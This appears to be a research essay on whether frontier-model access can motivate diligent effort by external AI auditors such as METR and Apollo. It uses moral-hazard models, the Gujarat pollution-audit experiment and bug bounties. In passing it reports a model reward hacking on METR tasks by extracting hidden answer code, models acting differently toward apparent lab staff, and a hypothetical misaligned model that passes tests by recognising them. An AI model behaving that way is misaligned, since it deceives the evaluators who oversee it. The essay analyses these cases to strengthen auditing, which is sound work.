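# Moral hazard without payments: access to frontier models as an incentive for external auditors

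## What an AI auditor does, and why its effort is hidden

An AI auditor tests an AI model, or checks the safety claims of the company that built it (the developer), from outside that company. Auditors concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, because a flaw in one could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and because developers keep private much of the information relevant to such risks. Regulators, customers and the public therefore rely on the auditor. They can read its report, but they mostly cannot see how thoroughly it investigated, and an auditor can save money by doing less. Economists call this problem moral hazard and usually address it with payments that depend on results. Access to models could also serve as an incentive, if an auditor kept its access, or got deeper access, only when its past findings were good.

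### Who audits, and what they get to see

METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task a model can complete alone and, lately, how much AI has sped up developers' research. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, studies how models behave and how well existing tests capture that behavior. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 covering long-running autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

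Other audits start from what the developer has said about itself. In 2026 METR read a private version of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, along with much other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

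Auditors' access varies widely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that at the end of 2025 most evaluators still used the same public interface as any customer. A few get more access. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought (the text a model generates on its way to an answer) and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR test their most capable internal models and had given it unpublished information on how they used and monitored them. This work led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

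Since the autumn, some auditors have worked inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI following models through training, evaluation and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests. The extent of the access is disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as appearing much more restrictive.

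An audit needs depth because examining only the finished model would miss some problems. Some of the worst risks arise while a developer uses a model internally, often long before release, and many depend as much on the controls around the model as on the model itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes both points and adds that tests of the final version could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development.

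Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on a given audit. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through a programming interface; chains of thought; a little internal information | Abilities that take sophisticated work to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
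| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

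The January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and the top two levels as not yet feasible. Apollo's four months at OpenAI look closer to AAL-2 in length and access.

An assurance level specifies what the auditor may see, which methods it should use and for how long. It does not guarantee that the auditor uses them carefully. Brundage and colleagues address this at AAL-3, where an oversight body reads the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Below AAL-3, readers largely have to trust that the auditor was diligent.

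### What effort consists of

Effort here means any costly work that raises the chance of finding a flaw that exists. Much of it goes into elicitation, which means building prompts and software that draw out what a model can do. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* reports that METR had little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025 and expected higher scores "with more elicitation effort". An auditor could also choose to stop early, and its scores would look no different from those of an auditor that ran out of time.

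An auditor also has to read the long transcripts that models leave during testing, because a score can mean very little until someone has done so. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to measure the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Counting the cheating as failure gave about 11.3 hours, counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an error range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. An auditor that had skipped the transcripts would have had a single figure and not known it was unreliable.

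Following up oddities takes time too. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer apparent employees of AI labs more cautiously. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, and that newer ones no longer do. A diligent auditor that suspects a model is reacting to who it appears to be has to rerun its tests under other identities, but a careless one can easily excuse skipping the reruns because nothing in the transcript looks wrong.

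Outsiders can see some of an auditor's inputs, such as the fact that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, but they can't see whether one of the six opened a puzzling transcript or let it go. A developer that serves the model through its own systems can at least count the auditor's queries, though the count is a poor measure of how much thought went into them. Published reports are of limited help. Brundage and colleagues found that they often leave out the details of method, and that auditors usually work under confidential contracts. Krywko notes that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, so readers have little to compare a report against.

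Deeper access can make an auditor's effort even harder for outsiders to see. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data, and Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers, which is a sensible concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of what it could and could not discuss, but outsiders cannot retrace its reasoning and so cannot judge the work behind it.

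### Why a null report tells so little

The problem is worst when an audit finds no serious flaw and the team issues a null report. Brundage and colleagues give a sample sentence for such a report at AAL-1: after three weeks of testing, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." A team could honestly sign that sentence after spending the three weeks building attack tools and testing a harmless model, or after only running a standard set of questions on a dangerous one.

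Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five has a serious flaw. A diligent auditor finds an existing flaw 60% of the time, a careless one 10% of the time, and neither reports flaws that do not exist. The diligent auditor then writes a null report in 88% of audits and the careless one in 98%. A null report from the diligent auditor lowers the chance that the model is flawed from 20% to about 9%, while one from the careless auditor lowers it only to about 18%.

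The reader does not know whether a diligent or a careless auditor wrote the null report. If both seemed equally likely beforehand, the report barely helps to tell them apart, since it lowers the chance that the auditor was diligent only from 50% to 47%. The reader therefore puts the chance of a flaw at 14% whoever did the work, and the careless auditor gets credit that the diligent one earned.

The problem gets worse if a model behaves differently when tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a coding model with a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it would write insecure code if it could. If a misaligned model misbehaved at random on 1% of tasks, whether or not it was being tested, 1,000 clean tests would cut the odds of misalignment to below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned model that reliably told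 tests from real use could pass all 1,000, and the odds would stay even. Running more of the same tests would then keep the auditor busy but do little to find misalignment. The auditor would have to make the tests harder to recognise, which is slower work and harder for a reader to appreciate.

### Moral hazard, and three problems that resemble it

Moral hazard arises when one party relies on another's effort but cannot observe it. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard account, in which an agent bears the burden of the work while a principal gets the benefit and sees the outcome but never the action. In an audit, the public is the principal and the auditor is the agent. For example, an audit team may know how to detect cheating in transcripts and have the transcripts, but read only one in fifty because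 the rest would take another month.

Incompetence can also produce the same report. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that any role without one goes unaudited. A team with no biologist may work hard and still miss a dangerous laboratory protocol. Incentives do little for that team in the short run, but training and money may help. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation.

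Economists use the term "adverse selection" only for hidden type, where the auditor knows something about itself before the work begins that the client does not. For example, a firm whose hacking tests are a year out of date might bid half its rival's price. A client that cannot tell good tests from outdated ones would hire the cheaper firm, and the better firm might leave the market. Accreditation is the natural remedy because the problem is which firm the client hires, but an accredited auditor can still put in little effort.

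A conflict of interest gives the auditor a stake in the answer. METR openly acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with developers, and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions in its early 2026 pilot. In some cases it also held back an unflattering claim, though only where the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions. Such a conflict affects what an auditor reports, whereas moral hazard affects how hard it searches, and an auditor with no stake in the answer may still prefer to do less work. Dütting and colleagues make the same distinction in their theoretical work, between incentives to report truthfully and incentives to exert effort.

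### The two-action model

In the simplest model, the auditor chooses between diligent and careless work. Diligence has an extra cost c and stands for full effort, the level of search the public would ask for if it could watch. A flaw exists with probability q. If it exists, a diligent auditor finds it with probability p1 and a careless one with probability p0. Someone other than the auditor then confirms the flaw, which makes it a verified finding, and the auditor receives a reward R.

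Diligence earns the auditor q × p1 × R − c on average, and carelessness earns it q × p0 × R. Diligence is at least as good when

q(p1 − p0) × R ≥ c.

The detection gap, D = q(p1 − p0), is how much effort raises the chance of a verified finding. The condition becomes **D × R ≥ c**. A flat fee cancels out of the condition because the auditor collects it whether or not it makes the effort.

Dütting and colleagues assume that payments cannot be negative and that the agent cares only about its average payoff. Under these assumptions, when the agent has two possible actions, the cheapest contract that gets it to work hard pays for only one outcome, the one that is the strongest evidence of hard work. In the example above, that outcome is a verified finding, which is six times as likely from a diligent auditor as from a careless one. A null report is slightly more likely from the careless auditor,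 so a bonus for null reports would reward carelessness.

The dollar figures in this example are invented. If diligence costs an extra $300,000, about the low end of what Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit, and q = 0.2, p1 = 0.6 and p0 = 0.1 as before, then D = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and R must be at least $3 million. A diligent auditor collects that reward 12% of the time, so its expected cost is $360,000. Of that, $300,000 covers the effort, and the other $60,000 is what a careless auditor would expect to earn by luck (2% of $3 million). The contract has to leave the diligent auditor at least $60,000 after the cost of effort, because otherwise carelessness would be more profitable.

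The expected cost is modest, but the single payment R is large and grows quickly as models get safer. If only one model in fifty has a serious flaw, D falls to 0.01 and R rises to $30 million, which the auditor collects 1.2% of the time. The expected cost is still $360,000. If models hide their flaws under test, the expected cost rises too. Suppose one model in five is flawed, as before, but even diligent work finds the flaw only 20% of the time. Then D is 0.02, R is $15 million, and the expected cost is $600,000.

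### The argument for contingent access

Access could replace the $3 million. Under contingent access, an access controller grants, deepens, renews or withdraws an auditor's access to a model according to the quality of the auditor's past findings. The access controller may be the developer, a public body or another third party. The case for contingent access has six premises.

1. Fees cannot buy full effort from auditors.
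2. Auditors value access to frontier models.
3. Someone can check the quality of an auditor's findings.
4. The stake is large enough: the access an auditor stands to gain or lose is worth enough to it to outweigh the cost of effort.
5. The access controller wants true findings.
6. Auditors have no other strong incentives.

Therefore contingent access brings out full effort.

The argument depends mostly on premises 2 to 5. In the simplest version, they replace R with V, the value the auditor places on access, so D × V must be at least c. If auditors do not care about access, V is small. If nobody can tell a good finding from a bad one, or the access controller would rather not hear about flaws, then access does not follow good work and gives auditors no incentive to make the effort.

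Premises 1 and 6 are needed for another reason. If an ordinary fee could buy full effort, or if auditors already worked as hard as they could to protect their reputations, contingent access might be harmless but pointless. Premise 6 is also needed because an auditor's other incentives, such as a wish to please the developer, could discourage effort strongly enough to outweigh the value of the access.

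The proposal also conflicts with a norm that the field has only just written down. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators accept no "payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings". The signatories want evaluators to be independent, and a developer that paid for favorable findings would most obviously threaten that. But the wording also covers a bonus for unfavorable findings, and continued access in return for good findings looks very much like an "other reward".

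## Why fees are said to be unable to buy effort

The first premise, that fees cannot buy full effort from auditors, rests on three facts. A flat fee is the same however hard the auditor works. A fee that depends on the verdict rewards the verdict rather than the effort, and American accounting rules forbid financial auditors to take one. Some AI auditors also refuse developers' money. These facts do not establish the premise, because auditors could also be paid for verified findings or for accuracy, and a large field experiment suggests that paying for accuracy can work.

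### Flat fees

A flat fee cancels out of the two-action model because the auditor receives it whichever action they choose. Raising it from $500,000 to $5 million (invented figures) would therefore not make the auditor more diligent. Hourly pay is slightly better because it rewards time, but the client sees only the hours billed, not what the auditor did during them.

A low flat fee can rule out effort, even though a high one does not guarantee it. If the fee is less than diligent work costs, a conscientious auditor loses money on every job, while a careless one can still make a profit.

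The fee level also matters when the auditor can lose future fees. An auditor that expects more well-paid contracts, and would lose them if caught being careless, has a reason to work, and a higher fee strengthens that reason. Economists call this an efficiency wage. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two works on the idea. Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that better pay makes agents less corrupt, provided somebody supervises them. A 2003 study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires found that higher wages cut corruption only where an audit was reasonably likely.

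Contingent access works the same way, with access in place of the wage. If auditors would work to keep their access, at least some of them should also work to keep a good fee.

### Pay for the verdict

A bonus for a clean verdict is worse than a flat fee, because careless auditors write more null reports. In the earlier example, a hypothetical $1 million bonus for a null report would be worth $100,000 more to the careless auditor than to the careful one. The developer does not have to offer the bonus openly, since an auditor that hopes for repeat business can guess which verdict the client prefers.

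The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, bars auditors from taking fees from audit clients that depend on a finding or result. Under Rule 3521, in its *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards*, an accounting firm "is not independent of its audit client" if, during the audit period or the engagement, it "provides any service or product to the audit client for a contingent fee" or "receives from the audit client, directly or indirectly, a contingent fee or commission". A fee is contingent if "no fee will be charged unless a specified finding or result is attained", or if the amount is "otherwise dependent upon the finding or result".

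The *Code of Professional Conduct* (2026) of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own body, has a similar rule. A member in public practice may not perform "any professional services" for a contingent fee for a client whose financial statements the member audits or reviews, or receive such a fee from that client. The definition of a contingent fee is almost the same as the PCAOB's. Fees may still vary with the complexity of the work, so an accountant can charge more for a hard audit but not for reaching a particular conclusion.

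The reason for the ban is clearest in tax work. An accounting firm whose fee grows with the tax credits it obtains for a client has a financial interest in large credits. In a 2004 letter, the *Office of the Chief Accountant* at the SEC, the US securities regulator, said this interest is inconsistent with judging independently whether the client's accounts state the credits accurately. Accounting Today's *SEC Slams 'Contingent Fee' Loophole* (2004) describes the problem as "a mutuality of interest" between firm and client.

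The ban's wording is broader than that reason requires. An auditor that earned extra for every confirmed error would have interests opposed to its client's, yet its fee would still depend on a "finding or result". The broad wording has some justification, because an auditor paid for bad news might exaggerate it, and a ban without exceptions is easier to enforce. But the ban exists to protect independence, so it is not evidence of whether a reward for confirmed errors would make auditors work harder.

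Neither rule was written for AI testing, and most AI auditors are not accounting firms. But Ohio Administrative Code's *Rule 4701-11-03* also bans contingent fees for reports under the accounting profession's attestation standards, which might include an Ohio accounting firm's formal report on a developer's safety claims. For everyone else, the ban is a voluntary norm, like the one in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. Whether continued access would count as a contingent fee is a separate legal question.

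### How METR and Apollo Research earn their money

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Most of its income comes from other donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR gives two reasons for keeping its funding independent, neither of which is about effort. Independence lets it pursue the research it thinks most promising and helps keep that research accurate. METR does accept model access from developers, as well as "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that other customers pay for by the amount of text processed.

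METR is not short of money. According to its *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for more than 100 AAL-1 audits at $600,000 each, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, although METR has many other plans for the money. An ordinary audit fee would probably change little at METR, even if its rules allowed one.

Funding auditors through donations has also drawn criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the AI Evaluator Forum's members are deeply entangled with the industry and with charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to that movement. In a sequel, *Manufacturing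 Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) adds that the forum's independence standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These criticisms are mainly about bias, but donations are also no better than fees at motivating effort. A donor usually cannot see how hard an auditor searched, and a grant paid regardless of effort gives the auditor no more reason to search hard than a flat fee does.

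Apollo Research generally asks the organizations it works for to pay fair market value, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It wants evaluation to grow into an industry like larger, established ones, and thinks evaluators should earn a fair return. It leaves open that other ways of paying may become promising later. Apollo refuses work where pay is "contingent upon the outcome", and it takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in an organization do not take part in evaluating it.

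Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It expected demand for its tests to outgrow what a nonprofit could serve. It also raised money from investors and set up a separate product team, which is building tools to monitor AI agents and will first approach companies at the forefront of developing or using such agents. These could include companies whose models Apollo tests. The conflict-of-interest rules it had published two months earlier cover grants and investments but do not mention product sales.

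OpenAI evidently accepts both approaches, since it signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other assessors on November 16, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR's rule removes one source of pressure to please developers, and Apollo's removes the most direct one. But neither rule gives staff a financial reason to read another transcript.

### The Gujarat experiment

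The best evidence against the premise comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and sample the plant's air and water emissions. Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing this properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in their study. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 (roughly $200 to $300). At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the required samples.

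An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could in principle lose its certification. But the regulator thought the reports useless and barely reviewed them, so the threat evidently did little.

With the regulator's help, the researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, in 2009 and 2010, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
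- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

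Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the back-checks showed 59% over. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

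The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they warn that these estimates depend on strong assumptions.

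The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers think the changes depended on one another. Without checks, for example, auditors could have kept the higher fee without doing more work, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still have won them business.

The evidence for the accuracy bonus is separate and weaker. After falling through the first year, reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the bonus began. Every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so no randomly chosen group went without the bonus for comparison. Something else might have changed that season, but the timing fits the bonus well.

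Auditors could also lose their place in the scheme. More of them wanted to join than it could take, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that some may have reported accurately in the first year because they feared exclusion later. This is close to contingent access, with well-paid work as the reward. The researchers say the fear may have been weak because the scheme lasted only two years, and because an auditor that switched from inventing readings to taking them spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit but earned only about 21,000 more.

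### Could AI auditors earn money for accuracy?

The Gujarat scheme worked on a task that was easy to repeat. An engineering college could test the same outlet for the same pollutants, and an auditor that had invented its numbers was likely to be wrong. But an AI auditor that reports no serious flaws without looking is likely to be right if most models have none, and a checker that also finds nothing will agree with it.

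In the running example, suppose a diligent second auditor repeats every audit and finds an existing flaw 60% of the time, whatever the first auditor did. The second auditor contradicts a careless auditor's null report in 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 10.8% of audits, and a diligent auditor's in 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 4.8%. If the first auditor earns a bonus whenever the second does not contradict it, diligence raises its chance of the bonus by only six percentage points.

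The bonus must then be at least $5 million to cover a $300,000 cost of effort. The diligent auditor collects it about 95% of the time, so the expected cost is about $4.8 million, excluding the second auditor's fee. In the same invented example, a reward for verified findings induced the same effort for $360,000. Paying for accuracy costs much more because it mostly rewards null reports, which a careless auditor can produce almost as easily.

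The bonus can be smaller when flaws are common. If four models in five had a serious flaw, $1.25 million would be enough, which is one attraction of planting flaws. Some parts of an audit, such as reading transcripts, already resemble the Gujarat task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often on METR's tasks, so a checker who reread one transcript in five would have a good chance of catching an auditor that hadn't read them. Paying for accuracy might therefore work quite well for transcript reading, even if it is a poor way to buy a search for one rare flaw.

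The checker needs a reason to work too. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the checking could never audit the plants in the study, which removed one motive for going easy. The researchers still warn that checkers and auditors might begin to collude if the scheme ran for longer. In an AI audit, a lazy checker would not need to collude, because it could report that it had also found nothing.

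### Bug bounties

Software companies have long paid outsiders for verified findings. In a bug bounty, a company invites people to look for security flaws, tries to reproduce each one they report, and pays for those it confirms, usually more for more serious flaws. People who find no flaws are not paid. Anthropic and OpenAI have run such bounties for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

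A bounty is the reward R in the two-action model, so a large enough bounty can induce full effort. But the bounty may need to be large. In the earlier invented example, it rose from $3 million to $30 million as flaws became rarer. An auditor with salaries to pay may also be unable to wait for a reward it seldom collects. Adding a flat fee would keep the auditor in business without weakening the incentive.

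Bounties also suit some audits better than others. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI could have put a price on each one, since a vulnerability either works or doesn't. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports would be much harder to price, because METR was judging how strong the evidence was.

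The developer that pays a bounty normally also decides whether a flaw is real and how serious it is, so it could save money and some embarrassment by rating a finding as minor. An outside judge would help with that, but not with a bounty that nobody claims, because outsiders would still not know whether many skilled people searched hard or a few people tried for an afternoon.

### Which payments the premise rules out

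Premise 1 holds for flat fees if the auditor cannot lose future work by being careless. It also holds for pay for a clean verdict, which discourages effort. Rewarding an unconfirmed alarming verdict would be little better, since an auditor could earn the reward by raising false alarms.

The premise does not rule out pay for verified findings or pay for accuracy. Both can reward effort if someone can check the work and the payments are large enough. Contingent access also requires checkable work and a large enough reward, so neither condition favors access over money.

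The remaining obstacles are who pays and what auditors will accept. METR objects to the source of the money. It already takes funding from Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, so a government bonus for accuracy would not obviously break its rule, but a bonus funded by compulsory payments from developers might. Apollo objects to pay that is "contingent upon the outcome". A reward for each confirmed flaw looks like such pay, but a bonus for accuracy is harder to classify because it pays the same whether the correct answer is good or bad news for the developer.

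The accounting rules leave a similar gap. The AICPA exempts fees fixed by "courts or other public authorities", but the PCAOB exempts them only if they also do not depend on a finding or result. A government body that paid financial auditors for accuracy might therefore satisfy the AICPA rule but break the PCAOB rule.

It is easier to defend the narrower premise that the fees AI auditors now accept do not buy full effort. Access may then be a better incentive than fees for an auditor like METR, which accepts access from developers but not money. That advantage would shrink if a public body began paying auditors from a central pool for findings or accuracy, as the Gujarat researchers did.

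## Access to a frontier model as a reward

The argument's second premise is that auditors value access to frontier models. Some clearly do, but an accounting firm has much less use for it than a research nonprofit. Access also differs from money in ways that limit its strength as an incentive.

### What access is worth, and to whom

A research nonprofit needs access to frontier models to produce its best work. METR could not have written its *Frontier Risk Report* without the internal models and unpublished information that four developers gave it. Governments and developers have more reason to listen to an organization that has seen such evidence, and researchers who want to study the strongest models have more reason to work there. An auditor that sees a model months before release also has time to build harder tests. Free computing, such as the tokens METR receives, is probably a minor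 benefit by comparison.

Access of this kind has no market price, but METR's efforts to protect it give some idea of its value. METR sorts sensitive information into six confidentiality levels, gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers testing a model see its output. New staff practice keeping secrets in mock questioning. METR would need some of these measures anyway because it also handles information from governments, but it probably wouldn't go to this much trouble if it didn't want the access.

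The same secrecy makes access less valuable, because an auditor that learns something important early but cannot say so gains less influence from it. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of nonpublic information, and it reserves broad statements about what any lab can or cannot do for official communications.

An accounting firm earns its income from fees and would publish little of what it saw. To the firm, access to a model is worth roughly the profit on the audits that require it, so the threat of losing access works like an ordinary efficiency wage.

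Other auditors are harder to classify. Apollo charges market rates but also does research on scheming, for which raw chains of thought and unreleased models are very useful. Accenture has no obvious need for either, but much of its planned spending on embedded evaluation could be wasted if Anthropic later denied it access and no other developer took Anthropic's place.

The number of developers an auditor works with also matters. METR's risk report involved four developers, so losing one would have left METR with three. An auditor that relied on a single developer would have more to lose and more reason to please that developer.

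### How access differs from money

A developer can always increase a bonus, but it cannot give an auditor more than full access. *Maximal Procurement under a Budget* (Immorlica, Wu and Lucier, 2024) studies rewards with a cap, including academic titles and prizes. In the model, a principal wants as much output as possible from an agent whose costs it does not know. The best scheme sets a single target for all the more efficient agents and gives the whole reward to any of them that reaches it, while less efficient agents get smaller rewards for producing less. The most efficient agents could produce more than the target but would earn nothing extra for it, and a larger reward does not change this. An auditor that already had full access would similarly have nothing more to earn. It would also have the advantage that the developer, unlike the principal in the model, could not see what it produced.

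An access controller can take away only the access an auditor already has, whereas a fine can exceed what the auditor earned from the job. A new auditor that uses the public interface like any other customer has almost nothing to lose, so only the hope of better access can motivate it.

Auditors cannot resell access or pay salaries with it. Early knowledge of a model might be worth a lot to an investor, but METR's confidentiality policy warns staff even about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. An auditor rewarded only with access therefore still needs donations or fees to cover its costs.

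Granting access also carries different risks for the developer than paying money does. Extra access may require little computing, but anyone who can see an unreleased model might leak it or have an account stolen. METR reduces this risk by allowing logins to most services only from approved devices and by monitoring for compromised accounts. The developer still has to trust those controls, and model internals or training logs would help a competitor far more than chat access would. A developer could therefore have good reasons to refuse deeper access even to an auditor that had earned it.

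Finally, access is the tool with which auditors find flaws. Suppose, in the running example, that an access controller punishes poor work with shallower access, and this cuts the diligent auditor's chance of finding an existing flaw from 60% to 30%. If the careless auditor's chance stays at 10%, the detection gap falls from 0.1 to

D = 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.04.

With shallow access, effort makes less difference to the result, so the stake needed to motivate it is two and a half times as large. Unlike a fine, reducing access also weakens the next audit, even if the auditor works hard. A diligent auditor's null report then lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 15%, instead of 9%.

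An auditor that lost access through bad luck could also wait years to regain it, because with shallow access even diligent work produces a verified finding in only about one audit in 17, half as often as before. Rewards have the opposite effect. If deeper access raised the diligent auditor's chance from 60% to 80% (also an invented figure), D would rise to 0.14 and the next audit would be better.

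An access controller could avoid some of the damage by separating the access an auditor needs for an audit from the access it wants for other purposes. Every auditor would get full access during an audit, but only those with good records could use the models for their own research afterwards or get early briefings on the next model. Auditors probably value these privileges less than access during the audit, since audits are a large part of the research an organization like METR does.

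### Prizes and bonuses

*Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* (Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz, 2025) compares money with rewards of this kind. In its model, an employer cannot see a worker's effort, only whether performance is high or low. The employer can pay a cash bonus or award a prize, such as a promotion, a larger budget or permission to work remotely. A bonus only moves money from the employer to the worker, but a prize also affects how well the organization runs. A larger budget, for example, makes a worker more productive up to a point, after which increasing it makes the employer worse off. The employer would therefore choose some normal prize, Q₀, even if it didn't need to motivate anyone.

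The cheapest contract gives more than Q₀ after high performance and less than Q₀ after low performance. It adds a cash bonus only after high performance, and only when the job requires strong incentives. The employer's profit peaks at Q₀ and is almost flat nearby, so a small change in the prize costs the employer very little but has its full effect on the worker's incentives. A cash bonus, by contrast, costs the employer its full amount from the first dollar.

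In one of the paper's numerical examples, the employer's profit from a prize of size Q is 10Q(1 − Q/2), which is highest at Q = 1. Raising the prize from 1 to 1.05 gives the worker an extra 0.05 and lowers the employer's profit by only 0.0125. Cutting it to 0.95 lowers profit by the same amount. The loss grows with the square of the prize's distance from 1, and once the prize reaches 1.1, any further reward is cheaper to give in cash.

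This is a good argument for combining contingent access with money. A developer or public body that wants audits would give auditors some access anyway. Making that access slightly deeper after good work and slightly shallower after poor work would create an incentive with little sacrifice, and it could add cash if that was not enough. If good work also shows that an auditor can use deeper access well, the access controller would want to grant it for that reason alone, so part of the incentive would require no sacrifice. But the argument favors small changes, and halving an auditor's chance of finding a flaw is a large one.

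In the model, the employer can also use prizes to punish the worker, which it cannot do with bonuses. A bonus can never fall below zero because the worker cannot pay the employer, but the employer can withhold a prize that would normally come with the job. This threat is weaker when the worker has good alternatives elsewhere, and the employer has to offer more to keep the worker. If the alternatives are good enough, the employer gives the same prize whatever the performance and relies on cash for all the incentives. This might apply to an accounting firm with plenty of other clients.

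Whether to reward success or punish failure depends largely on which is rarer. Madsen and colleagues find that employers should tie incentives more to the less common outcome, because they then have to act on them less often. Since even a diligent auditor rarely produces a verified finding, this favors giving auditors deeper access after a finding. Cutting access after every null report would punish a diligent auditor 88% of the time. Punishment is better suited to a rare failure that points clearly to careless work, such as missing a flaw that any competent team would have found.

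### Better models in return for data

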